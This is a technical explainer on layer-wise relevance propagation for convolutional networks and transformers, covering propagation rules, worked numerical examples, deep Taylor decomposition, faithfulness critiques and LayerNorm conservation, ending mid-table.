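# Layer-wise relevance propagation in convolutional networks and transformers, and why softmax attention is hard to attribute faithfully

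## What relevance propagation computes

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) is a method for explaining a single output of a trained neural network. It starts from the number the network produced, such as its score for the class "rooster", and passes that number backward through the layers until every input feature has a share of it. The features are pixels in an image model and tokens (words or pieces of words) in a language model. The share that a feature or an intermediate neuron receives is its relevance, and the relevance scores of all the input features for one prediction form an attribution. People usually view an attribution as a heatmap over the image or text.

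Attributions are useful because accuracy figures don't show why a model makes its predictions. In *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*, Samek, Arras and colleagues describe a competition-winning image classifier that recognised horses by a copyright tag. Such a model does well on a benchmark whose horse pictures carry the tag but fails on horse pictures without it. An attribution can expose this problem by showing that the relevance is on the tag rather than the horse. Attributions can also show whether a model relies on a person's age or social status.

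LRP explains a class's score rather than its probability. The last layer of a classifier produces one real number per class, called the class score or logit, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by the sum. A class's probability can therefore rise merely because another class's score fell. Samek and colleagues start from the pre-softmax score, which they interpret as the total evidence for the class. When the network has made a mistake, they suggest starting from another class, such as the correct one. For a language model, the corresponding number is the next-token logit, the score of one candidate for the next token. In *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) explain the difference between the logits of two forms of a verb, so that the relevance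 helps show why the model scored one form higher than the other.

### The two architectures

A convolutional network slides small grids of weights over an image. At each position, the convolution multiplies the values under the grid by the weights and adds the products, so each output number responds to a local pattern such as an edge. A ReLU, the function max(0, z), then sets negative results to zero. Pooling layers shrink the image by replacing each small window with its maximum or average. After several rounds, fully connected layers, in which every neuron receives every value from the layer below, compute the class scores. VGG-16, a common example, takes 224×224 colour images and uses 3×3 convolutions and 2×2 max-pooling. According to *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks* (2026), it has 138.4 million parameters, 13.6 million ReLU units and 1000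 output scores.

A transformer works on a sequence of tokens, each represented by a vector. Learned matrices map each vector to a query, a key and a value. To update a token, an attention head takes the dot product of that token's query with the key of each token it can attend to, and divides by √d_k, where d_k is the dimension of a key. The results are the attention logits. A softmax turns them into attention weights, which are positive and sum to one, and the head outputs the sum of the value vectors, each multiplied by its weight. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi et al., 2024) writes the weights in matrix form as A = softmax(QKᵀ/√d_k) and the output as O = AV.

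A transformer block has three more parts. A residual connection adds the attention step's input vector to its output vector. A feed-forward layer, with its own residual connection, applies a linear map, a nonlinearity and a second linear map to each token's vector separately. Normalisation layers keep the vectors at a steady scale. LayerNorm, for example, subtracts the mean of a vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation. Some models normalise before attention and the feed-forward layer, and others normalise after each. After the last block, a language model computes the logit for each candidate next token as the dot product of the last position's vector and a learned vector for that token.

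The most important difference between the architectures for LRP is that a convolutional network multiplies signals by weights that stay fixed after training, while a transformer multiplies the values by attention weights that it computes from the input.

### Relevance, messages and conservation

*On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, July 2015) introduced LRP for neural networks and for older image classifiers that apply kernel machines to statistics of local image features. According to the web page *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* from Fraunhofer HHI, which helped develop the method, researchers later extended it to recurrent networks, one-class support vector machines and k-means clustering.

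Bach and colleagues define LRP by constraints, and several different algorithms can satisfy them. Write R_j for the relevance of neuron j, and R(i←j) for the message from j to a neuron i in the layer below, meaning the part of R_j that goes to i. The first constraint is that the messages leaving a neuron add up to its relevance:

Σ_i R(i←j) = R_j

The second is that a neuron's relevance is the sum of the messages that reach it:

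R_i = Σ_j R(i←j)

Together they give conservation, which means each layer passes down as much relevance as it receives from above. The relevances of the input features therefore sum to the output score f(x).

This leaves open how a neuron divides its relevance. The obvious guide is the forward computation. Neuron j computes z_j = Σ_i x_i w_ij + b_j, where x_i is the value of input neuron i, w_ij is the weight on the connection and b_j is a constant, the bias. The product x_i w_ij is the contribution of neuron i, and the basic rule divides relevance in proportion to contributions:

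R(i←j) = (x_i w_ij / z_j) R_j

For example, suppose a layer has inputs x₁ = 2, x₂ = 1 and x₃ = 3, and two neurons without biases, y₁ = 2x₁ − x₂ = 3 and y₂ = x₂ + x₃ = 4. If the output score is f = 2y₁ + y₂ = 10, the relevance of each neuron is its contribution to that score, which is 6 for y₁ and 4 for y₂. Since x₁ contributes 4 and x₂ contributes −1 to y₁'s value of 3, x₁ receives 4/3 of y₁'s relevance and x₂ receives −1/3 of it.

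| Input | Message from y₁ (relevance 6) | Message from y₂ (relevance 4) | Relevance of the input |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ = 2 | 4/3 × 6 = 8 | 0 | 8 |
| x₂ = 1 | −1/3 × 6 = −2 | 1/4 × 4 = 1 | −1 |
| x₃ = 3 | 0 | 3/4 × 4 = 3 | 3 |
| Sum | 6 | 4 | 10 |

The input x₂ ends with negative relevance because on balance it pulls the score down. Without it the score would be 11.

Relevance here depends on both the weights and the values in this particular input, whereas sensitivity analysis uses only the derivative of the output. In the example, the derivatives are 4, −1 and 1. If x₃ were zero, they would stay the same, but the relevance of x₃ would drop to zero. *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2016) defends this behaviour on the intuitive grounds that a feature should count as relevant if the classifier reacts to it and the feature is present.

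Neurons usually apply a nonlinear activation function to z_j before passing the result on. The basic rule doesn't use the derivative of that function. Bach and colleagues point out that the activation function affects the split only through R_j, the amount of relevance to divide, so the rule also works for activation functions with kinks or jumps.

A bias absorbs part of the relevance. Suppose y₂ has a bias of 1. It now equals 5, the score is 11, and the relevance of y₂ is 5. The basic rule sends 1 to x₂ and 3 to x₃, and the bias absorbs the remaining 1, so the input relevances no longer sum to the score. In general, the inputs to neuron j receive a total of R_j(1 − b_j/z_j). Achtibat and colleagues regard the absorbed relevance as preserved, since the bias can be treated as an extra neuron whose value is always one. Arras and colleagues note that the input relevances sum exactly to the score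 only when all biases are zero, and that setting them to zero is a good way to check an implementation.

A more serious problem arises when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel, because z_j is then close to zero and the messages can become arbitrarily large, with opposite signs. Much of the work on rules for convolutional networks aims to limit their size.

### Gradient×Input as a propagation rule

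Gradient×Input is a simpler method that multiplies each input by the derivative of the output with respect to that input, R(x_i) = x_i · ∂f/∂x_i. Although its definition doesn't refer to layers, *XAI for Transformers* (Ali, Schnake et al., 2022) shows how to read it as a form of LRP.

Let x_i be the inputs of any layer and y_j its outputs. The chain rule relates the derivatives above and below the layer:

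∂f/∂x_i = Σ_j (∂y_j/∂x_i)(∂f/∂y_j)

Multiplying both sides by x_i turns the left side into R(x_i). On the right, the same definition applied to the outputs gives R(y_j) = y_j · ∂f/∂y_j, so R(y_j)/y_j can replace ∂f/∂y_j. The result is a rule for passing relevance from outputs to inputs, with the convention that 0/0 counts as 0:

R(x_i) = Σ_j (∂y_j/∂x_i)(x_i/y_j) R(y_j)

For a linear layer, the derivative ∂y_j/∂x_i is the weight w_ij, so the formula becomes the basic rule. In the worked example, the score in terms of the inputs is f = 4x₁ − x₂ + x₃, and Gradient×Input gives 8, −1 and 3, which matches the table.

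The formula also lets us test whether a layer conserves relevance by comparing the sum of R(x_i) over its inputs with the sum of R(y_j) over its outputs. The sums are equal if Σ_i x_i · ∂y_j/∂x_i = y_j for every output j. By Euler's theorem on homogeneous functions, this is true wherever the layer is differentiable and scaling all its inputs by a positive factor scales its outputs by the same factor. Linear layers without biases pass, and so do ReLU, average pooling and max-pooling. A unit that squares its input fails because its derivative is 2x, so it passes down (2x)(x/x²)R(y) = 2R(y), twice what it received. If every layer passes, the whole network conserves relevance. If the total at the input is wrong, comparing the sums layer by layer shows where relevance is gained or lost. Ali and colleagues traced the loss of conservation in transformers to attention heads and LayerNorm in this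 way.

Gradient×Input attributions sum to the output at each layer of a ReLU network without biases, even though the network as a whole is nonlinear. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) is therefore too strict in stating that they do so only when f is linear. Samek and colleagues reach the same conclusion by approximating such a network with a first-order Taylor expansion around a reference point close to the origin. As that point approaches the origin, the unexplained constant term vanishes.

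### Conservation, faithfulness and plausibility

Conservation is a weak requirement. A method that gave the entire score to one arbitrary pixel and zero to the rest would satisfy it. Bach and colleagues warned in 2015 that a conserving decomposition is neither unique nor sure to be meaningful. Their counterexample for a linear classifier divides the score in proportion to the absolute size of each contribution. In the worked example, the contributions 8, −1 and 3 would become relevances of about 6.7, 0.8 and 2.5. These still sum to 10, but x₂ now appears to support an output that it reduces.

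An attribution should also be faithful, meaning that it should reflect what the model's output depends on. Achtibat and colleagues apply this requirement to layers, arguing that among decompositions that conserve relevance, a faithful one should approximate the original function as closely as possible. This is easy for a linear function without a bias, because a feature's relevance is exactly the amount by which the score falls when the feature is set to zero.

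Nonlinearity removes that agreement, even in a very small network. If we apply a ReLU to y₁ and y₂ in the worked example, the score and the relevances don't change, because both values are positive. But setting x₁ to zero now makes y₁ zero instead of −1, so the score falls from 10 to 4, a drop of 6, while the relevance of x₁ is 8. If x₂ is already zero, removing x₁ does lower the score by 8. The effect of one feature depends on another, and one number per feature cannot represent this dependence. Heatmaps assume that different parts of the input contribute independently of each other. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) identify this assumption in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, though they do not necessarily endorse it.

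Gradient×Input conserves relevance exactly on ReLU networks without biases, but it can still give poor attributions in deep networks. Samek and colleagues report that its implicit reference point lies far from most real inputs, which produces spurious negative relevance. They add that the gradients of deep models vary so erratically that attributions based on them are noisy. Checking that the relevance scores sum to the output would not detect either problem.

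Faithfulness also differs from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. A heatmap highlighting the horse would look right to anyone, but it would be wrong for the classifier that relied on the copyright tag. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a judge who sees a model's prediction of reoffending along with an explanation and takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case there, because the judge would have no good reason to trust it but probably would. They conclude that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement of an explanation's quality, because people who already knew how the model reached its output would not need the explanation. An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is correct and random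 punctuation when it is wrong. Its users would make better decisions, even though the highlighted tokens have nothing to do with how the model works.

Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that it is more useful to ask how faithful a method is for a given model, task or group of inputs than to treat faithfulness as a yes-or-no property, because an explanation simplifies the model and will always fail to match it on some inputs. Faithfulness is hard to measure, since there is no direct record of the model's reasoning to compare with an explanation. Researchers rely on proxies, such as removing features and observing how the output changes. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a doctoral thesis, describes validating faithfulness as an open problem, because the proxies rest on different assumptions and their results can vary across tasks and models.

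## Choosing rules for a convolutional network

The basic rule conserves relevance, but when a neuron's positive and negative contributions partly cancel, it assigns the inputs scores that are large relative to the neuron's own relevance. Suppose a neuron without a bias has three inputs that contribute 2, −2 and 1, so its value is 1, and its relevance is also 1. The basic rule assigns the inputs relevance scores of 2, −2 and 1. These sum to 1, but their absolute values sum to 5. If this happens in layer after layer, the heatmap fills with large positive and negative scores.

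Researchers have proposed several other rules that limit this growth. Each gives up something, usually some of the negative evidence or exact conservation of relevance. The same formulas apply to convolutional and fully connected layers because both are linear.

### Rules for hidden layers

The contribution of input i to neuron j is z_ij = x_i w_ij, and the neuron's total is z_j. A superscript + means that negative values are set to zero, and a superscript − means that positive values are.

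The ε-rule adds a small constant to the denominator, with the same sign as z_j:

R(i←j) = z_ij / (z_j + ε·sign(z_j)) · R_j

With ε = 0.25, the example neuron sends 1.6, −1.6 and 0.8. These sum to 0.8, and the remaining 0.2 is absorbed. In general, a neuron passes on a fraction |z_j|/(|z_j| + ε) of its relevance. A neuron with value 10 passes on 98% and one with value 0.01 only 4%, so the rule removes most of the relevance of neurons whose inputs are very weak or nearly cancel. It doesn't change the ratio of positive to negative messages.

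The γ-rule, which Montavon, Binder and colleagues (2019) introduced in the chapter *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation: An Overview*, favours positive weights instead:

R(i←j) = x_i(w_ij + γw_ij⁺) / Σ_k x_k(w_kj + γw_kj⁺) · R_j

The γ-rule assumes that the inputs are not negative, which is true of ReLU outputs. With γ = 0.25, the positive contributions grow by a quarter, to 2.5 and 1.25, and the total becomes 1.75. The messages are 1.43, −1.14 and 0.71. A tutorial from TU Berlin covers the basic rule, the ε-rule and the γ-rule with one formula. It replaces each weight w with a function ρ(w) and adds ε to the denominator, so one piece of code can implement all three.

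As γ grows without limit, the γ-rule turns into the z+-rule, which uses positive contributions only:

R(i←j) = z_ij⁺ / Σ_k z_kj⁺ · R_j

The example neuron now sends 0.67, 0 and 0.33. The αβ-rule divides positive and negative contributions separately and then combines them:

R(i←j) = (α z_ij⁺/Σ_k z_kj⁺ − β z_ij⁻/Σ_k z_kj⁻) · R_j, with α − β = 1

Setting α = 1 and β = 0 gives the z+-rule. With α = 2 and β = 1, the messages are 1.33, −1 and 0.67. Some papers, including *Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP* (Kohlbrenner, Bauer and colleagues, 2019), write the condition as α + β = 1 and make β negative. The rule is the same, but the sign of β has to be flipped when copying parameters from a paper into code that uses the other convention. If the neuron has a bias, it is added to the denominator that matches its sign and absorbs a share of the relevance, as *Playing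 the Network Backward* (2026) sets out.

| Rule | Messages for contributions 2, −2, 1 | Sum | Sum of absolute sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 2, −2, 1 | 1 | 5 |
| ε = 0.25 | 1.6, −1.6, 0.8 | 0.8 | 4 |
| γ = 0.25 | 1.43, −1.14, 0.71 | 1 | 3.29 |
| α = 2, β = 1 | 1.33, −1, 0.67 | 1 | 3 |
| z+ | 0.67, 0, 0.33 | 1 | 1 |

The last column explains much of the difference in noise. Under the αβ-rule, the absolute sizes of a neuron's messages sum to at most α + β times its relevance, whatever the weights are. Over L layers the total can grow by a factor of at most (α + β)^L, which is 1 for the z+-rule. The basic rule has no such limit. Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan (2025) study this growth more generally in *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions*. They write LRP as a product of modified gradient matrices and derive upper bounds on the singular values, which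 measure how much a matrix can stretch a vector.

With α = 2 and β = 1, the αβ-rule always gives the negative inputs a total of −1 times the neuron's relevance, however weak they are. If the contribution of −2 in the example shrank to −0.02, that input would still receive −1, whereas the γ-rule would give it about −0.005. Even when the negative contributions nearly cancel the positive ones, the γ-rule keeps the size of the negative inputs' combined share below 1/γ times the neuron's relevance, which is four times for γ = 0.25. If a neuron has no negative contributions, the second fraction in the αβ-rule is 0/0. If the code counts it as zero, α = 2 makes the neuron pass down twice the relevance it received.

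The z+-rule produces the least noisy heatmaps, but it cannot mark a feature as evidence against the class because all the relevance it assigns has the same sign as the class score being explained. Kohlbrenner and colleagues warn that the αβ-rule assumes positive activations, which the output layer doesn't guarantee. If the class score is negative, the sign of every relevance value may flip.

### The first layer, pooling and batch normalisation

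The input layer needs its own rule because pixel values can be negative after preprocessing. Zero is also a poor neutral value for a pixel. If black is coded as 0, the basic rule gives every black pixel zero relevance, even when the network responds to a dark patch. The bounded-pixel rule, also called the zB-rule, uses the lowest and highest values that pixel i can take, l_i ≤ 0 and h_i ≥ 0:

R(i←j) = (x_i w_ij − l_i w_ij⁺ − h_i w_ij⁻) / Σ_k (x_k w_kj − l_k w_kj⁺ − h_k w_kj⁻) · R_j

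The numerator equals (x_i − l_i)w_ij⁺ + (x_i − h_i)w_ij⁻, so it is never negative. It measures how much the pixel raises the neuron above the lowest value the pixel could have given it. If pixels range from 0 (black) to 1 (white), a black pixel with weight −1 has a numerator of 1, because a white pixel would have lowered the neuron by 1.

For inputs without fixed bounds, Samek and colleagues list the w²-rule, which divides relevance in proportion to w_ij² and ignores the input value. The flat rule divides relevance equally among a neuron's inputs. This lowers the heatmap's resolution, because it shows which region of the image the neuron took input from but not which pixels in that region mattered.

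In max-pooling, the largest value in the window receives all the relevance. Average pooling is a linear layer with equal positive weights, so the rules for linear layers apply. When its inputs come from a ReLU, no contributions are negative, so the basic rule, the γ-rule and the z+-rule all give the same result.

Batch normalisation rescales each channel of a convolution's output. During training it uses the mean and spread of the current batch of images, but afterwards it uses fixed values μ_j and σ_j, together with a learned scale g_j and shift t_j. It computes

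y_j = g_j(z_j − μ_j)/σ_j + t_j

With fixed constants, this is a linear map plus a bias, and it merges exactly into a convolution that comes directly before it. The new weights and bias are

w′_ij = (g_j/σ_j)w_ij and b′_j = (g_j/σ_j)(b_j − μ_j) + t_j

Users merge batch normalisation into a neighbouring linear layer after training and before running LRP, so that the rules only apply to convolutions, fully connected layers, ReLUs and pooling. The order of the layers determines which linear layer they use. Samek and colleagues explain an image model whose blocks apply convolution, ReLU and then batch normalisation. The ReLU separates the normalisation from the convolution before it, so users have to merge the normalisation into the next linear layer.

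### Why ReLU networks are the easy case

If a small change to the image doesn't switch any ReLU on or off, the whole network acts as a linear function of the image. For a network without biases, we can write this function as

f(x) = W_L M_{L−1} W_{L−1} … M_1 W_1 x

Here W_l holds the weights of layer l, and M_l is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each active ReLU and a 0 for each inactive one. Max-pooling fits the same form, since it selects one value from each window. The derivative of f is the product of all the matrices that multiply x, so Gradient×Input sums exactly to f(x) on such a network.

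Gradient×Input adds up the effect of every path from a pixel to the output. The ε-rule also multiplies each path's effect by |z_j|/(|z_j| + ε) for every neuron j on the path where the rule applies. As ε goes to zero, these factors go to 1 and the attribution approaches Gradient×Input. With a small ε, the two methods are hard to tell apart in practice. Kohlbrenner and colleagues left the ε-rule out of their results table because its scores matched those of the basic rule.

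Conservation is therefore easy to achieve in a ReLU network, and the harder problem is noise. In the worst case, the number of linear regions grows exponentially with depth, so the region around an image can be tiny. This helps explain why the gradients of deep networks vary so erratically, an effect called gradient shattering.

### Deep Taylor decomposition

*Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* (2015) offers a mathematical justification for several of these rules. It starts from the first-order Taylor expansion, which approximates a function near a reference point x̃:

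f(x) ≈ f(x̃) + Σ_i (x_i − x̃_i) · ∂f/∂x_i, with the derivatives taken at x̃

If f(x̃) = 0, the terms of the sum divide the whole output among the inputs. A good reference point x̃ is hard to find for a whole deep network. It should resemble the image, give an output of zero, and have derivatives that are not noisy. Deep Taylor decomposition avoids this search by making a separate, much simpler expansion for each neuron.

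It assumes that the relevance of neuron j is the neuron's output multiplied by a positive constant c_j. The relevance is then a rescaled ReLU, which is exactly linear wherever the neuron is active. Start at the actual input x and move in some direction v until the neuron's value reaches zero. Taking that point as the reference gives

R(i←j) = v_i w_ij / Σ_k v_k w_kj · R_j

The constant c_j cancels, and each choice of direction produces a rule. Suppose the inputs of the example neuron are all 1 and its weights are 2, −2 and 1.

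| Rule | Direction v_i | Reference point | Distance from the input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | x_i | (0, 0, 0) | 1.73 |
| γ = 0.25 | 1.25x_i for positive weights, x_i for others | (0.29, 0.43, 0.29) | 1.16 |
| z+ | x_i for positive weights, 0 for others | (0.67, 1, 0.67) | 0.47 |
| w² | w_ij | (0.78, 1.22, 0.89) | 0.33 |

The ε-rule's reference point lies in the same direction as the basic rule's, but closer to the neuron's actual input. With ε = 0.25, it is at (0.2, 0.2, 0.2), where the neuron's value is still 0.2, which is the amount the rule absorbs. Samek and colleagues attribute the basic rule's noise to its distant reference point, and the advantage of the ε-rule and the γ-rule to their closer ones. Achtibat and colleagues later derived their attention rules within the same framework.

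The αβ-rule with β above zero has no such derivation. *Playing the Network Backward* derives it differently, using two players who trace a route from the output back to the input. At each neuron, the current player chooses an input at random, with probabilities set by the inputs' contributions, and a negative weight passes the turn to the opponent. A neuron's relevance is the output multiplied by the difference between the weights of the routes that reach it on one player's turn and those that reach it on the other's. This recovers the full αβ family on ReLU networks.

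Sixt and Landgraf (2022), in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, criticize how the theory chooses reference points and argue that it justifies too much. A first-order expansion of a ReLU network is exact only if the reference point lies in the same linear region as the input. They prove that working layer by layer doesn't enlarge the permitted region, because a neuron's relevance depends on all the layers above it. A reference point that is valid for one isolated neuron may therefore be invalid for the network.

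The attribution depends on how the reference point changes when the input varies slightly. If the reference point stays fixed, the method reduces to the derivative multiplied by the difference between input and reference, which is Gradient×Input when the reference is zero. The result is then no more stable than the gradient, which the theory was meant to improve on. If the reference point moves with the input, its own derivative enters the formula, and a suitable choice of reference point can produce any attribution.

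Sixt and Landgraf also tested whether the usual rules pick valid reference points. They built a three-layer ReLU network with ten inputs and random weights, drew 1000 random inputs, and compared the network's gradient at each input with its gradient at the reference point. The two gradients should always be equal, but no rule achieved this for every input. Some reference points produced the same output as the original input, so they could not explain that output. These failures refute a general guarantee, but because the network was tiny and untrained, they don't show how often the rules fail in trained image classifiers. Sixt and Landgraf expect deeper networks to do worse because they have more linear regions.

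The theory is still useful because it shows what each rule compares the input with, and the bounded-pixel rule follows from it if the reference must be a possible image. But it does not single out one correct rule for a hidden layer. Montavon and colleagues advise users "to ask the human what kind of explanation is most understandable for him". Choosing a rule this way favors plausible explanations, so the rule still needs a separate test of faithfulness.

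### Composite recipes

Early applications used one rule for the whole network. Kohlbrenner and colleagues illustrate the drawbacks using VGG-16 and an image of a tiger cat and a Bernese mountain dog. The basic rule produces a noisy heatmap. The z+-rule produces a clean one but highlights nearly the same areas for "tiger cat" as for "Bernese mountain dog". A composite recipe assigns different rules to layers at different depths to avoid both problems.

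| Part of the network | Montavon and colleagues | Kohlbrenner and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected layers near the output | Basic rule at the very top, then ε-rule | ε-rule with small ε, or basic rule |
| Upper convolutions | ε-rule | αβ-rule with α = 1 or 2 |
| Lower convolutions | γ-rule | αβ-rule with α = 1 or 2 |
| Input layer | Bounded-pixel rule | Flat rule or bounded-pixel rule |

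Near the output, relevance has passed through few layers and so has accumulated little noise. Negative relevance is also most useful there, because the weights of these layers separate one class from another. Samek and colleagues argue that in the lower convolutions it is hard to tell whether each pixel has a positive or negative effect. They consider it more practical to assign relevance to groups of pixels, and favoring positive contributions does this.

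The composite recipe gave separate heatmaps for the cat and the dog, although VGG-16 was trained only on images with one label. Kohlbrenner and colleagues could also adjust the level of detail with the flat rule. Without it, the heatmap highlighted the cat's fur pattern. Using it in the three lowest convolutions made the detail coarser, and using it throughout the convolutional part left only the general area of the animal. The flat rule is unsuitable for fully connected layers because each neuron there receives every value from the layer below, so an equal split would erase all information about location. In the team's measurements, the best composite put a larger share of relevance inside the boxes around labelled objects than any single rule did.

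These recipes are starting points for image classifiers, and other networks may need different ones. Samek and colleagues report that the ε-rule worked well throughout a convolutional network for text, and that the z+-rule worked well for deciding which parts of a network to prune. For an unfamiliar ReLU network, they suggest first trying the z+-rule in every hidden layer, partly because it has no parameter to tune. If an objective measure of quality is available, they recommend searching over rules and parameters. But the next objection applies most strongly to using the z+-rule everywhere.

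### Positive-only rules lose track of later layers

*When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) shows that the z+-rule makes an attribution nearly independent of the later layers of a deep network. Since those layers separate the classes, heatmaps for different classes look almost the same.

This happens because the z+-rule carries relevance from layer to layer through matrices whose entries are all zero or positive. Multiplying these matrices mixes their columns with non-negative weights, so the columns become more and more alike. Under mild conditions, the product approaches a matrix of rank 1, whose columns all point in the same direction. Such a matrix turns any starting vector into a multiple of one fixed heatmap. The layers above can change only the heatmap's brightness and sign, and most software rescales the brightness.

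For example, suppose each layer has two neurons. The first sends 0.7 of its relevance to the first neuron below and 0.3 to the second, and the second sends 0.4 and 0.6. After five such layers, the relevance is (0.572, 0.428) if it all started at the first neuron and (0.570, 0.430) if it all started at the second, so the starting point has almost no influence on the result.

Now suppose that each neuron sends 2 times its relevance to the neuron directly below and −1 times to the other. This also conserves relevance. After five layers, the two starting points lead to (122, −121) and (−121, 122). The attributions are completely different, but in each one a total relevance of 1 is split into two large numbers of opposite sign. Negative messages preserve the information about which class is being explained, but they also amplify noise. Most of the choices in a composite recipe are responses to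 this conflict.

Sixt and colleagues measured the convergence on 200 ImageNet photographs with VGG-16 and ResNet-50, a deeper network with residual connections. They replaced the relevance at a late layer with pairs of random vectors, propagated each pair down, and computed the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. The similarity reached at least 0.99 for almost all the modified propagation methods they tested, including the αβ-rule with the common setting α = 2, β = 1. With α = 5 and β = 4, convergence was weaker on VGG-16, but the heatmaps were noisy. For one photograph, the rescaled z+ heatmaps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were almost identical. Randomising the weights of later layers also barely changed the heatmaps.

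The basic rule avoided this problem because it equals Gradient×Input on these networks, and products of ordinary gradients don't converge in this way. DeepLIFT also avoided it. DeepLIFT explains the difference between the outputs for an image and a reference image, and its rule lets positive and negative relevance influence each other. When Sixt and colleagues removed that interaction, DeepLIFT converged too. They did not test the γ-rule. It keeps some negative messages, but it approaches the z+-rule as γ grows, so the same problem must return when γ is large enough.

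One reply is to use a composite recipe, with the basic rule or ε-rule in the fully connected layers. The heatmaps of VGG-16 then depend on the class. Sixt and colleagues accept this but call the fix partial. Relevance still converges inside the convolutional part, so the upper layers can brighten or darken coarse regions of the heatmap but cannot change the fine detail within them. The fix is even weaker in ResNet-50, which has a single fully connected layer. The average pooling below that layer passes the same gradient to every position of a 7×7 grid, and the overlapping convolutions then mix the small differences that remain.

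In another reply, Arras, Osman and Samek (2022) tested attributions on CLEVR, a set of computer-generated scenes with questions about the objects in them. They found that the z+-rule highlighted the objects each question was about, and suggested that convergence might matter only in very deep networks. Sixt and Landgraf repeated the setup with a model that answered 93.47% of the questions correctly and compared 1000 heatmaps. The heatmap changed when they changed the question, but did not visibly change when they explained a wrong answer instead of the right one.

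They trace this to the model's design, which joins a representation of the question to the image features before the final layers. The question therefore affects the activations, and through them the heatmap, even if the layers that choose the answer have no influence on the heatmap. The heatmap can highlight the right object without explaining why the model answered "sphere" rather than "cube". This is strong evidence against reading a z+ heatmap as an explanation of why the model chose a particular class.

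*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) argues for a more modest reading, in which attributions such as those from the z+ rule represent the input information that the model used in its decision, rather than a score for each input. On that view, a z+ heatmap can help to find a copyright tag that a classifier relies on, but it cannot show which of two classes the tag favoured. Answering that question requires at least signed rules in the upper layers, and comparing the heatmaps for both classes is an easy check.

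### Equivalent networks can receive different attributions

LRP follows the computation step by step, so its result can depend on how a network arranges that computation. This violates implementation invariance, which requires the same attribution for any two networks that compute the same function.

Here the example neuron computes ReLU(2a − 2b + c) from non-negative inputs a, b and c. A second network first computes p = ReLU(2a − b) and q = ReLU(b − 2a), passes b and c through unchanged, and then outputs ReLU(p − q − b + c). Since p − q equals 2a − b, both networks give the same output for every input.

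| Rule, with a = b = c = 1 | One-layer network | Two-layer network |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 2, −2, 1 | 2, −2, 1 |
| γ = 0.25 | 1.43, −1.14, 0.71 | 1.39, −1.22, 0.83 |
| z+ | 0.67, 0, 0.33 | 0.5, 0, 0.5 |

The basic rule gives the same attributions for networks that compute the same function, because it equals Gradient×Input and the gradient depends only on the function. The γ-rule and the z+-rule depend on how the network groups positive and negative contributions. In the two-layer network, b cancels part of a's contribution inside p before the z+-rule can discard the negative part, so a receives less relevance. The rules that reduce noise therefore also break implementation invariance. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues) proves a related violation for rules used in attention.

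Batch normalisation causes the same trouble in real networks. Suppose two inputs contribute 4 and −1 to a convolution, giving 3, and the normalisation multiplies this by −1 and adds 5, giving 2. If we apply the z+-rule to the normalisation as a separate layer, its only positive contribution is the constant 5, which receives all the relevance and leaves none for the inputs. Merging the normalisation into the convolution first changes the contributions to −4 and 1, with a bias of 5. The second input then receives a sixth of the relevance, and the bias receives the rest.

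The standard remedy is to merge the layers before propagation. This gives the same attribution to a network with batch normalisation and to its merged copy, which makes results from different software easier to compare. It doesn't help with the two ReLU networks above, which have no normalisation layer to merge. Samek and colleagues present the dependence on a network's structure as a trade-off for a method that needs only one backward pass and avoids noisy gradients. One could also argue that two networks which reach the same output by different steps need not have the same explanation. This argument is somewhat convincing when the networks differ because of training, but much less so when they differ only in whether an engineer merged two layers.

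## What breaks in a transformer before the softmax is reached

A ReLU network without biases conserves relevance under Gradient×Input because scaling the inputs of any layer scales its outputs by the same factor. Several operations in a transformer block don't scale this way. For each operation, the table shows how much of the incoming relevance Gradient×Input passes down in total, and how LRP methods usually correct it.

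| Operation | Relevance passed down | Usual correction |
|---|---|---|
| Linear map without bias | 100% | None |
| Residual addition | 100% | None |
| LayerNorm or RMSNorm | Almost 0% | Treat the divisor as a constant |
| Product of two computed signals | 200% | All to one factor, or half to each |
| GELU activation | 129% at input 1, −53% at input −1 | Identity rule |

### Normalisation layers

Batch normalisation merges into a neighbouring linear layer because its mean and spread stay fixed after training. LayerNorm computes the mean m and the variance Var from the entries of the current token's vector, so there are no fixed constants to merge. Leaving aside a learned scale and shift, its output is

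y_j = (x_j − m)/√(Var + ε)

Here ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. It has nothing to do with the ε-rule.

To test conservation, multiply every input by t. The mean becomes tm and the variance t²Var, so the output becomes t(x_j − m)/√(t²Var + ε). The derivative of this expression at t = 1 equals the sum that the conservation test requires:

Σ_i x_i · ∂y_j/∂x_i = y_j · (1 − Var/(Var + ε)) = y_j · ε/(Var + ε)

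For LayerNorm to conserve relevance, the products of gradient and input for each output y_j would have to sum to y_j. Ali and colleagues proved that Gradient×Input keeps only the fraction ε/(Var + ε) of the relevance. With Var = 1 and ε = 10⁻⁵, the fraction is about 0.00001, so a total of 10 above the layer becomes 0.0001 below it. Almost all the relevance is lost because doubling a token's vector barely changes LayerNorm's output, so the derivative in that direction is close to zero.

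Individual entries can still receive large scores. Suppose a token's vector is (3, 3, 1, 1), which has mean 2 and variance 1, so LayerNorm turns it into (1, 1, −1, −1). If the output score is f = 4y₁ + y₂ + 2y₃ + y₄ = 2 and ε is negligible, the relevance scores are as follows.

| | Relevance of the four entries | Sum |
|---|---|---|
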